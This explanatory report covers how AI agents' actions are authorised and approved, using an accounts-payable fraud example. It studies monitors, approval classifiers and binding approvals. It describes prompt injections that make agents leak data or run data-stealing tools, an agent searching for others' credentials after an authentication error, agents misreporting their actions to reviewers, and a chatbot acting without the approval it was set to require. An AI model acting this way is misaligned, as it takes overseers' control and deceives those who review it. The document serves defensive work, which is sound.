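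In 400 coding episodes, no unauthorised field, effect or call got through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the effect wasn't authorised, and 35 because the authorised action didn't solve the task. The gate enforced its policies in these episodes, but such policies are laborious to write correctly. An audit of the policies for 24 kinds of action found 18 problems, half of them high-severity, including free-text fields that were too permissive and approval expressed in ordinary prose.

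CXI governs what may choose an action but not who may read the action's contents, so the company would still need reader labels to protect S-204's price.

### Keeping a running account

Some limits depend on how the agent produced a result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

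Reader labels handle this badly because the totals inherit any restriction on the raw rows. The system either blocks the auditor from both the rows and the totals, or lets the whole file through.

Hossain and colleagues' Cumulative Consent Ledger keeps a history of the agent's actions. A recorder outside the model logs what each call did, without relying on the agent's description. A tracker builds a graph linking each file the agent copied or derived to its source files. Before a consequential action, a monitor works out the combined effect of that action and earlier ones, then compares it with the user's original restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

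The reviewer sees the restriction in the user's own words, the exact action, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement links to the logged events behind it. The screen shows no verdict on whether the action breaks the restriction, because the reviewer decides that.

Hossain and colleagues tested the display with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

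| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The ledger and the full log show the same facts, so the difference in results between them measures the value of organising those facts. After adjustment, the ledger did 7.9 percentage points better, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Even with the ledger, they approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests, although the study gave them far more reason to be suspicious than someone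 who rarely sees an attack would have.

The monitor did better as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. In 120 attacked runs with each of two small open models, it cut unsafe effects from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its memory of those steps. This is good evidence that most of the detections depended on that memory.

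These tests used repeated variants of only 24 attack templates. The monitor also depends on a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of the log, the monitor recognised 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking unknown cases reduced completion of harmless runs to 76.7%. A company would face the same choice between missing violations and blocking harmless work if its agent used a tool that doesn't report what it did.

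### Harm that only judgement can catch

Neither remedy helps when the agent uses permitted data to make a permitted but wrong choice. Costa and colleagues found a mild case in a task that involved changing a user's password if any recent bank transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the untrusted description of one payment, so the model relied on amounts and dates, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success and the change violated no policy, but the model had never checked the description, which it could have asked to see.

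An attacker can aim for such mistakes. In a position paper, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define a property they call judgment integrity. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on request q after reading data d, and let δ be added text that doesn't change the correct answer. Then the decision should not change either:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives a better score to one that describes itself as widely admired. The agent breaks no rule, since reading the paper and scoring it are its job. They say CaMeL fully protects the agent's instructions and data flows, but not its judgement. Isolating the untrusted text can't solve this, because the agent has to weigh that text as evidence. They add that training makes models more resistant to manipulation but doesn't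 guarantee that they will resist it.

They anticipate the objection that the property is too vague to be useful, and reply that naming the gap is worthwhile even if nobody can yet close it. A good forgery is a harder problem for their definition. If a fraudster's note looks exactly like a genuine one from S-204, even a perfect reasoner can't tell them apart by reading. The agent then needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a call to a contact on file, which its instructions may require. The company can turn part of that instruction into a permission by having the finance system refuse any proposal without a record of such a call, but someone still has to judge whether the person who answered was convincing.

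This is the strongest reason to keep good instructions and training alongside credentials. Instructions and training make bad decisions less common, while credentials and data-flow rules limit the harm a bad decision can cause. Santos-Grueiro's tests show both effects. Under attacks designed to make them let untrusted text choose a protected field, open models did so in 196 of 300 cases. A prompt explaining the policy reduced this to 67, and from 85 of 400 to none among commercial models. The gate stopped the remaining unauthorised proposals.

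## What human approval catches and who may give it

Even with all these checks, the company relies on a person to reject a well-made forgery of a supplier's note. That works only if the person is independent of whoever made the proposal and examines it properly.

### Separation of duties

Accountants use separation of duties, which means that no one person can authorise, carry out and record the same transaction. For example, the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details doesn't approve them, and somebody else compares the payments with the bank statement. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock to payments.

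Software teams do the same with code. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and the team can require a colleague to approve it before it's merged into the main code. GitHub doesn't let its Copilot cloud agent approve or merge a pull request. If the team requires approvals, approval from the user who asked Copilot for the pull request doesn't count, and another reviewer has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Without this rule, a developer could have the agent write a change, approve it as if it were a colleague's, and merge it without anyone else reviewing it.

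Accounts payable has the same loophole. A finance manager who may approve changes could ask the agent to propose replacing supplier S-204's bank account with her own, then approve the proposal. Restricting approval to managers doesn't prevent this, so the finance system has to compare the approver's identity with the requester's on each transaction. The agent's token identifies the user who started the task and the agent, and the system should reject an approval from either. If a task runs overnight on someone's standing authority, that person counts as the requester. A second agent is a poor substitute for a second person because the same forged note may deceive both agents.

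Human approval fails as a check if the agent can reach the approver's credential. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files and environment variables for other tokens. If such a search turned up a finance manager's token, the agent could approve its own proposal and the finance system would accept it. Someone submitting a forged invoice would then have to deceive only the agent. The approval log would also lose its value as evidence, because a manager who had approved nothing couldn't prove it, and one who had approved a fraud could blame the agent.

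### What a 97% approval rate means

In its original default mode, Claude Code asked the user before running most commands or editing files. Anthropic's March account reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

These rates alone don't show that reviewers were careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that people became less careful either, because the models and users may have changed.

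Many users take steps to avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than a preference. Software therefore shouldn't stop asking for approval just because a user has clicked "allow" many times.

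Many approval prompts also give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' use of files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

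### One dangerous command among many safe ones

To test human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, a second model that reviews actions in place of the user.

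The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A tired reviewer adds little protection to a classifier. If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked, so the ones it missed were apparently harder for people to spot as well.

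Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may already have been faster clickers. Fatigue within a session can't be the main explanation for the poor result, because even if everyone had done as well as the early group, the testers would have blocked only about 180 commands instead of 143.

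The setting may explain more of it, because the testers weren't in their own codebases and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer whose customers depend on a database might read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product, and benefits if customers let it work for hours without interruption. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% that the classifier missed and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. In his example, a software package comes with instructions for the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a tool that actually steals data. A human or automatic reviewer probably couldn't detect this from the command alone.

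Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes production changes, so manual sessions may have included more work that could go badly wrong.

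The experiment is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands in a stream of routine ones. It is much weaker evidence about a finance manager who decides on a few bank changes a day with the invoice in front of her. However, the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' test of approval screens also approved many unsafe requests, even though they made only a few decisions each.

### Reviewers over several months

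Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents during 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

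Over the same months, reviewers' approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so they hadn't become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' pull requests didn't get shorter, so easier reviews are an unlikely explanation. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the period. If the agents' code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on.

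Experience may also change how people supervise agents, not only weaken their supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A person who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may be more useful than one who clicks through every prompt, provided the damage happens more slowly than it did at PocketOS, where it took nine seconds.

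### How the automatic classifier decides

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in Claude Code on every plan. In the March design, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without review. The classifier reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' results, which might contain injected text.

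The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped while trying to help.

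The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

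Ambiguous requests are much harder. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests that deliberately left the scope unclear, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" when some of them belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 81% of the 142 out-of-scope actions, partly because 51 were file edits, which the classifier never saw. But the classifier also allowed 70% of the actions it did review. These figures aren't comparable with the 17%, because Ji and colleagues wrote the requests to fall on the boundary of what the user had authorised.

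In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran these requests in November on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. A stronger checker model didn't reliably help. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to give any second-stage verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block.

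In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit the checkers were expected to enforce appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool result. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limit, for example that the agent may delete only development files that Alex owns and that belong to one project. The checkers' miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents received these sentences and repeated the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a busy user's would be.

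### A judgement and a fixed permission

Unlike a fixed permission, a classifier depends on a model's interpretation of the situation. Codex's checker, for example, rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. When the limits were stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. A fixed permission would have refused all 30, whatever their likely effect.

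A model's verdict can also depend on who appears to be asking. *Ajar*, a 2026 study of agent defences, tested auto mode by making the agent propose particular tool calls. When the instruction to make the call was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call tested. This may be reasonable on a developer's own computer, but a clerk who asks the agent to change S-204's account has no authority to approve the change.

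Claude Code has some limits that depend on a classifier's judgement and some that don't, and their names are easy to confuse. An administrator can write a "soft deny" rule, which the classifier weighs along with everything else and a developer's own exception can override. Auto mode also has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside server. The classifier should never approve these actions, even if the user asks, but it still has to recognise them. A deny rule in the organisation's permission settings acts before the classifier, and neither the user nor the classifier can override it.

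The sentences that Yang and colleagues added name an environment, an owner and a project. If the service records those three facts, the company can put the same limit into a credential instead of relying on a model to apply it. The classifier can then be used for questions the credential can't settle, such as whether the user meant to delete a file she owns.

### Constant prompts or opaque review

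Users of current products often have to choose between answering many prompts and trusting a reviewer they can't inspect. Michael and Roesner compared the 21 proposed permission systems in their survey with five commercial agents, which they tried in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked them to approve every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, didn't let them set any permissions and opened Gmail without asking.

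The Claude chatbot seemed to offer a middle course by letting users set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked". But it created an email draft without asking even when "needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log recorded that the call required no approval. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Codex was more transparent about its automatic review, which users could turn on or off only for all tools at once.

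Of the 21 academic proposals, 12 reduce the work of specifying permissions, often by having a model predict them or translate them from plain language. Only three rely on asking the user to judge actions as they happen. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, while most of the commercial products do. Without that option, users can't correct a permission that a model predicted wrongly, which may be worse than having to answer a tiresome prompt.

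Hidden automatic review also undermines separation of duties. If "approved" in a log can mean either that a manager approved the change or that a model inferred her consent, someone reading the log can't tell whether a second person looked at it. The finance system should record which one happened, and accept only the manager's own approval for a new bank account.

### Fewer and larger decisions

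The accounts-payable agent shouldn't need human approval to open an invoice or file a proposal, because its credential already limits what those steps can do. A fixed limit should block anything that must never happen, such as the agent approving a change, and the reviewer should never be prompted to lift it. The reviewer then only has to decide whether the company should pay S-204 into this account from now on. At 50 requests a week, she would decide about ten each working day.

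Users seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code can research a task and write a plan before it edits anything, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates measure different things, because choosing "no" is also the normal way to ask for changes to a plan, so many rejections are probably about design rather than safety. The tester study didn't include dangerous plans, so it doesn't show how many of them people would catch.

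Approving a plan in Claude Code doesn't restrict the agent to the plan's steps. It switches the session into another permission mode, often auto mode, where the classifier reviews the agent's later actions. To make the approval binding, the company would have to turn the plan into a list of permitted calls, as CaMeL's interpreter in effect does, and tie each approval to something more specific than a general description of the work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that products tend to show detailed previews for file edits and plans, while most approval prompts show only a raw command on one line.

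A larger decision also gives the agent more room to persuade. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked through a dataset with an AI agent. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments when explaining their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were reasonable, but a reviewer who relies on the agent's account of the evidence may add little judgement of her own, even when she holds a separate credential.

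S-204's reviewer should therefore see the invoice, the current account and the record of a call to the contact on file before the agent's recommendation. The company can also measure how well she does with the tester study's method, by filing an occasional forged proposal and counting how many she rejects. It could mark the forgeries in the finance system so that approving one can't change the real record. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person examine long runs of approvals, which would help show whether a reviewer has stopped reading.

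## Tying an approval to one action and one version of the record

When S-204's reviewer presses "approve", the finance system needs to record exactly what she agreed to. If it stores only "bank change approved", the approval could apply to any account number. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agents, says that an approval covers one exact effect on one exact state, "never a goal".

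### What the approval contains

The finance system starts from a complete description of the change:

```
operation:       replace_bank_account
supplier:        S-204
new_account:     40128837
record_version:  7
```

It then computes a digest of this text, which works as a fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used digest function, the result is 256 bits long whatever the length of the text. An extra space or a different order of fields would also change the digest, so every program involved has to write the description in the same standard form. If C(a) is the standard form of action a, and H is the digest function, an approval that holds the digest h covers a later request a′ only if

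H(C(a′)) = h

The approval combines this digest with several other fields:

| Field | In the example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Replace the bank account | The agent could use the approval to raise the supplier's credit limit |
| Target | Supplier S-204 | The change could go into another supplier's record |
| Digest of the full action | A 256-bit value | The agent could enter any account number |
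| Record version | 7 | The write could overwrite an edit the reviewer never saw |
| Approver | The finance manager | The finance system couldn't check that she may approve the change and didn't request it |
| Expiry | 14:15 today | Someone could use a forgotten approval months later |
| Single-use number | A long random number | One approval could authorise the same action twice |

The digest already covers the first two fields and the version, but a log that also lists them in plain words is easier to check.

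The version number alone would stop most repeats of this change, because the write moves the record to version 8. But a payment might leave the record it names unchanged, so a used approval would still match. And if the system uses a digest of the record's contents as its version, restoring the old bank account also restores the old version, and a used approval would match again. The single-use number prevents reuse in both cases, provided that the finance system stores the numbers it has accepted.

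*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a fuller format and uses a $2.4 million transfer as its example. The approver uses her own key to sign all the fields together, so the company that runs the approval software can't forge her approval. The format also names the service that should accept the approval and includes a digest of the policy in force. If the company tightens its policy, an approval given under the old one no longer counts. The signature proves only which registered key was used to approve the action, so the company has to use its own directory to establish whose key it is.

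In both Schrock's example and the one in UT Austin's slides, the approval expires after 15 minutes. In Schrock's format, the issue time is one of the fields the approver signs, so the 15 minutes include the time she spends reading. A reviewer who has to telephone S-204 could easily need longer. For a bank change, it makes more sense to start the 15 minutes when she signs.

All the fields also have to come from the same approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how separate checks can go wrong. Suppose one manager approves a change at version 7 of a record. The record moves to version 8, and another manager approves the change at that version but then withdraws her approval. If the system checks whether any approval is still in force, it will find the first one. If it separately checks whether any approval names version 8, it will find the second.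 It will then make the change even though no current approval covers version 8.

Santos-Grueiro found this exact failure only in constructed cases, but GitHub fixed a related one. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), a change could once collect its approvals from separate pull requests that contained the same code. A team that required two approvals could therefore merge a pull request with fewer than two. GitHub now counts an approval only towards the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

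### One changed digit

Suppose the reviewer approves account 40128837, and the agent then asks the finance system to enter 40128838. The finance system writes out the action it is about to perform and computes the digest itself, because the agent could send the approved digest with a different account.

| | Approved | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| New account | 40128837 | 40128838 |
| Digest (invented and shortened) | `6b1f…e20c` | `d947…83aa` |

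The digests differ, so the finance system refuses the request. Changing one digit of the account number flips about half of the digest's 256 bits, so a nearly correct number doesn't produce a nearly matching digest. The chance that two given actions share a digest is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a pair.

If the reviewer was deceived and approved the fraudster's account, the digest will still match. A match also doesn't show that the facts behind the approval still hold. *AgentEnvelope* (McPhillips, 2026) gives the example of a robot with a signed instruction to collect a trolley from a particular bay. If someone moves the trolley, the signature remains valid but the instruction is out of date. To guard against this, the finance system has to compare the approved record version with the current one at the moment of the write.

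In an example from UT Austin's slides, a teacher approves a make-up quiz for one student. The approval lists the facts it depends on: the opening and closing times, a digest of the questions, that nobody has attempted the quiz, and that it isn't yet published. If any of these has changed when the software is about to publish the quiz, the software must stop and prepare a new request. A list like this is useful when the relevant facts are spread over several records, but somebody has to think of every fact that matters.

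### A screen built from the action itself

A reviewer can't tell from a digest which action it covers, so she relies on the description on her screen. If the agent writes that description, she can approve one action but sign a different one. Schrock's draft therefore requires the signing software to build its display from the exact action that the digest covers.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built and tested a system that works this way. The agent sends its proposed call to a gateway on another computer. The gateway puts the call into standard form, stores it, computes the digest, and returns only a reference number to the agent. The reviewer opens a page on her phone, where the gateway shows the stored call. If she approves, a passkey (a signing key held on the phone) signs the digest together with the reference number and a single-use number. The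 gateway then runs the call it stored. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the gateway rejects them.

The display lists every recipient and account in the title, makes invisible characters visible, and separates names chosen by the agent from the system's labels. It shows the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted.

In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outside address. Kodathala and colleagues showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, but refused it when they saw the gateway's display.

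Across 23 attacks, these models caught 30% when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the display. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when judging from the display and none when judging from the description. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text in place of real messages. The models cited the placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The flaw explains little of the improvement on attacks, because the models would still have caught 92% if every attack refusal that cited a placeholder were counted as a miss.

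Kodathala and colleagues also replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo in which the agent lied about its action. Their simulated reviewer compared everything on the screen with the user's task. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the agent's description and 3% of the time with the gateway's display. Those 3% were actions that the policy allowed without anyone's approval. But when the reviewer believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, 54% succeeded even with the gateway's display. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

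No people took part in these tests. The language models read the display carefully even with the agent's explanation beside it, but human reviewers may behave more like the trusting simulated reviewer. The results are good evidence that a description written by the agent can hide an attack completely, but they don't show how often a finance manager would notice an attack on a better screen.

Approval screens that leave out details are also risky. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who sometimes overlooks differences, and found that 20% of attacks succeeded when the screen showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% when it showed everything. They found a similar weakness in the sample approval card for AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents. AP2 ties the approval to a merchant's identifier, but the card shows the merchant's name, so two merchants could look the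 same. S-204's reviewer would face the same problem if her screen read "Change bank account for S-204" without the account number. She needs to see the old account, the new account and the version of the record, all taken from the finance system.

Even with the full display, the models did worst, at 88%, when the attacker had replaced a visible value with another plausible one. A fraudster's account number would be one such replacement.

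Showing the same display on the agent's own computer instead of a separate phone made no measurable difference to the results, but no test involved an attacker who controlled that computer's screen. The phone protects against such an attacker, and the passkey's signature gives an auditor something to verify later. Kodathala and colleagues used a protocol-checking program to prove the design's main guarantees. The proof requires three assumptions: the reviewer decides from the trusted part of the screen, only she can register her key, and the page is honest. The page must be honest because the phone signs the digest without displaying what it covers, so a dishonest page could show her one action and obtain her signature for another.

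Schrock's format can include a digest of the display, which lets an auditor check later that the text prepared for the reviewer matched the action. The digest can't prove that the reviewer saw the text or understood it.

### Seventeen flaws in released products

Mismatches between an approval and the action that follows have occurred in widely used software. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 public security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. To be included, an advisory had to describe an approval, or a standing rule that acted as one, and a lasting effect outside the limits of that approval or rule. Santos-Grueiro set these criteria before reading the advisories and left out four debatable cases.

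In 12 of the 17 advisories, the product did something the approval had never covered, and nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, the facts changed after the approval, but the approval stayed in force. The table groups the advisories by kind of mismatch and gives an accounts payable equivalent for each.

| What went wrong | Advisories | Accounts-payable equivalent |
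|---|---|---|
| **Nothing had changed** | **12** | |
| The screen left out part of the action | 2 | The reviewer sees the new account but not a change to the payment terms |
| The approval was checked against only part of the command | 4 | Approval of one new account lets the agent enter another |
| The action ran in another place or with other settings | 5 | An approval for the test system works in the live one |
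| A name led to different content | 1 | The reviewer approves one invoice and the system uses another with the same file name |
| **Something had changed** | **5** | |
| Someone edited the content after the approval | 2 | The proposal keeps its number but now contains another account |
| A name came to point to something else | 2 | "S-204" now refers to a different company |
| The policy became stricter | 1 | A queued change goes through after the company bans such changes |

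Checking again for changes just before the action would not have helped the first 12, because nothing had changed. Those products needed approvals that specified more of the action, or a stricter comparison between the approval and the action. Several fixes made the product show the approver more information or store more of it with her decision.

Santos-Grueiro also examined which fact each fix checks. In 14 cases, any current approval tied to the complete action would include that fact, such as the full command or the computer it runs on. The other three depend on something outside the request: the contents of a script, the program a name leads to, and the folder a link points to. A digest of the request alone would miss all three. The supplier example includes the record version for the same reason.

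Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, two concern Cursor and two concern Claude Code, so they show that these mismatches happen, but not how common they are in agents generally. OpenClaw's share may partly reflect how many researchers examine it and how readily its developers publish flaws. The classification is Santos-Grueiro's own, though a language model that independently classified 12 of the advisories agreed on 11.

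### What current frameworks check

In October 2026, Santos-Grueiro compared how four tools that developers use to build or run agents connect an approval to the action that follows.

| Tool | What it ties the approval to |
|---|---|
| LangChain's approval component, 1.4.4 | The call's position in the list of waiting calls |
| OpenHands SDK, 1.47.0 | Nothing narrower than the group: one confirmation runs every waiting action |
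| OpenAI Agents SDK, 0.23.1 | The call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, checked when the tool runs |
| Claude Code | For file access, the file to which the path leads, checked again on opening |

The OpenAI kit comes closest to the digest check in the supplier example, since changing a digit of the account number would change the fingerprint. Claude Code's documented check covers a different risk, that a path now leads to a different file than it did at approval. LangChain and OpenHands don't recheck the approval policy or any outside record when the tool runs. None of the four checks would by itself detect that S-204's record had moved from version 7 to version 8.

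Kodathala and colleagues tested an overlapping group of frameworks by trying to change an action between its approval and its execution. Of the eight approval mechanisms for which they could measure this, three (including the one in the OpenAI kit) blocked the change, one partly blocked it, and four allowed it. LangGraph was one of those four. It runs whatever arguments are in its saved state when the agent resumes. An attacker would first need access to that state or to the function that resumes the run, so the weakness matters less in a company where only a trusted service has this access.

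Five of the mechanisms, again including the OpenAI kit's, could carry out an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier saved state of the run. The approvals had no expiry or single-use number, so the restored run treated them as unused. A fingerprint of the arguments doesn't prevent this, because the repeated action is identical to the approved one.

Developers can add the missing checks themselves. Santos-Grueiro connected LangChain to a system that verifies approvals, using 187 lines of extra code and no changes to LangChain. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit already computes a digest over the whole action and accepts each approval only once. It rejected the altered actions that Kodathala and colleagues sent it.

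### Payments, signatures and code review

Regulators and software companies worked out much of this before agents existed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) governs how banks and other payment firms confirm that a customer has authorised a payment. Under Article 5, the firm must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee of an online payment. The resulting authentication code is specific to both, and "any change to the amount or the payee" invalidates it. The firm must also protect the integrity of what the payer sees, and Article 4 lets it accept each code only once.

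The protection depends on which fields the code is tied to. The European Banking Authority (EBA) points out that the regulation doesn't specify how to identify a payee, though an international bank account number (IBAN) is one way. If a bank used only the name, the code would still match a payment to "S-204" at a fraudster's account. For a batch of payments, the code has to match the total and the list of payees. Under that wording, someone could swap the amounts for two payees without invalidating the code.

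This rule wouldn't protect the company from a forged change of bank details. Once the fraudster's account is in S-204's record, the payer sees that account, approves it and receives a valid code. Article 13 of the regulation addresses a similar risk by requiring customers to authenticate fully when they add or change an entry in a list of trusted payees. The bank may then skip this step for later payments to those payees. The company's supplier file works much like such a list, so a change of account needs careful approval as well as the payment.

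The US Food and Drug Administration has had rules on electronic signatures since 1997. Section 11.70 requires companies to link each signature to its record so that nobody can use ordinary means to cut it out, copy it or transfer it to falsify a record (FDA, 2024). Section 11.50 requires the signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. An agent's approval system also needs to record that meaning, because a manager who has marked a proposal as read hasn't necessarily agreed to it. Section 11.70 is mainly about signatures that end up on the wrong record and, unlike the payment rule, doesn't state that a later edit cancels the signature.

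GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the closest parallel to the supplier record, an option to dismiss stale approvals. When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub records the exact set of changes she approved. If new commits alter that set, GitHub dismisses her approval, and nobody can merge the code until someone approves it again. GitHub also dismisses the approval if the merge base, the version of the code from which the two branches diverged, introduces new changes after the review. The set of changes corresponds to the new account number, and the merge base corresponds to version 7 of S-204's record.

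The final merge also has to match the approved work. Before June 2023, a developer could prepare the merge on her own computer, add changes that nobody had reviewed and send the result to the protected branch. With the option on, GitHub now rejects a locally prepared merge unless its contents are identical to those of the merge GitHub would produce.

Teams have to turn this protection on, and GitHub's branch rules don't apply to administrators by default. Unless the team extends the rules to administrators, an agent using an administrator's token could merge code that nobody has approved.

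## Checking the approval again at the moment of the write

The reviewer has approved account 40128837 for S-204 at version 7 of the record, and the agent now requests exactly that change, so the digests match. But she may have signed ten minutes ago, and since then she may have withdrawn her approval or a colleague may have edited the record. The finance system has to rule out both before it writes.

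### The gap between check and use

Programmers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that checks a resource before using it, even though the resource can change in between and invalidate the check. In the classic case, a program with high privileges confirms that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. If the user replaces the file with a link to another file between the two steps, the program writes to that other file, which the user had no permission to change.

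The gap between checking an approval and acting on it is longer with agents. An ordinary program acts within a fraction of a second of the check, but a language model takes several seconds to choose its next step, and a human reviewer may take hours.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made an early attempt to measure the problem in agents. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, consists of the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. Labeling by hand, they found 56 tasks in which one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed, as when an agent finds a free hour in a calendar and then books it. Nobody changed anything between the calls, so the figure measures how common these gaps are, not how often they cause harm.

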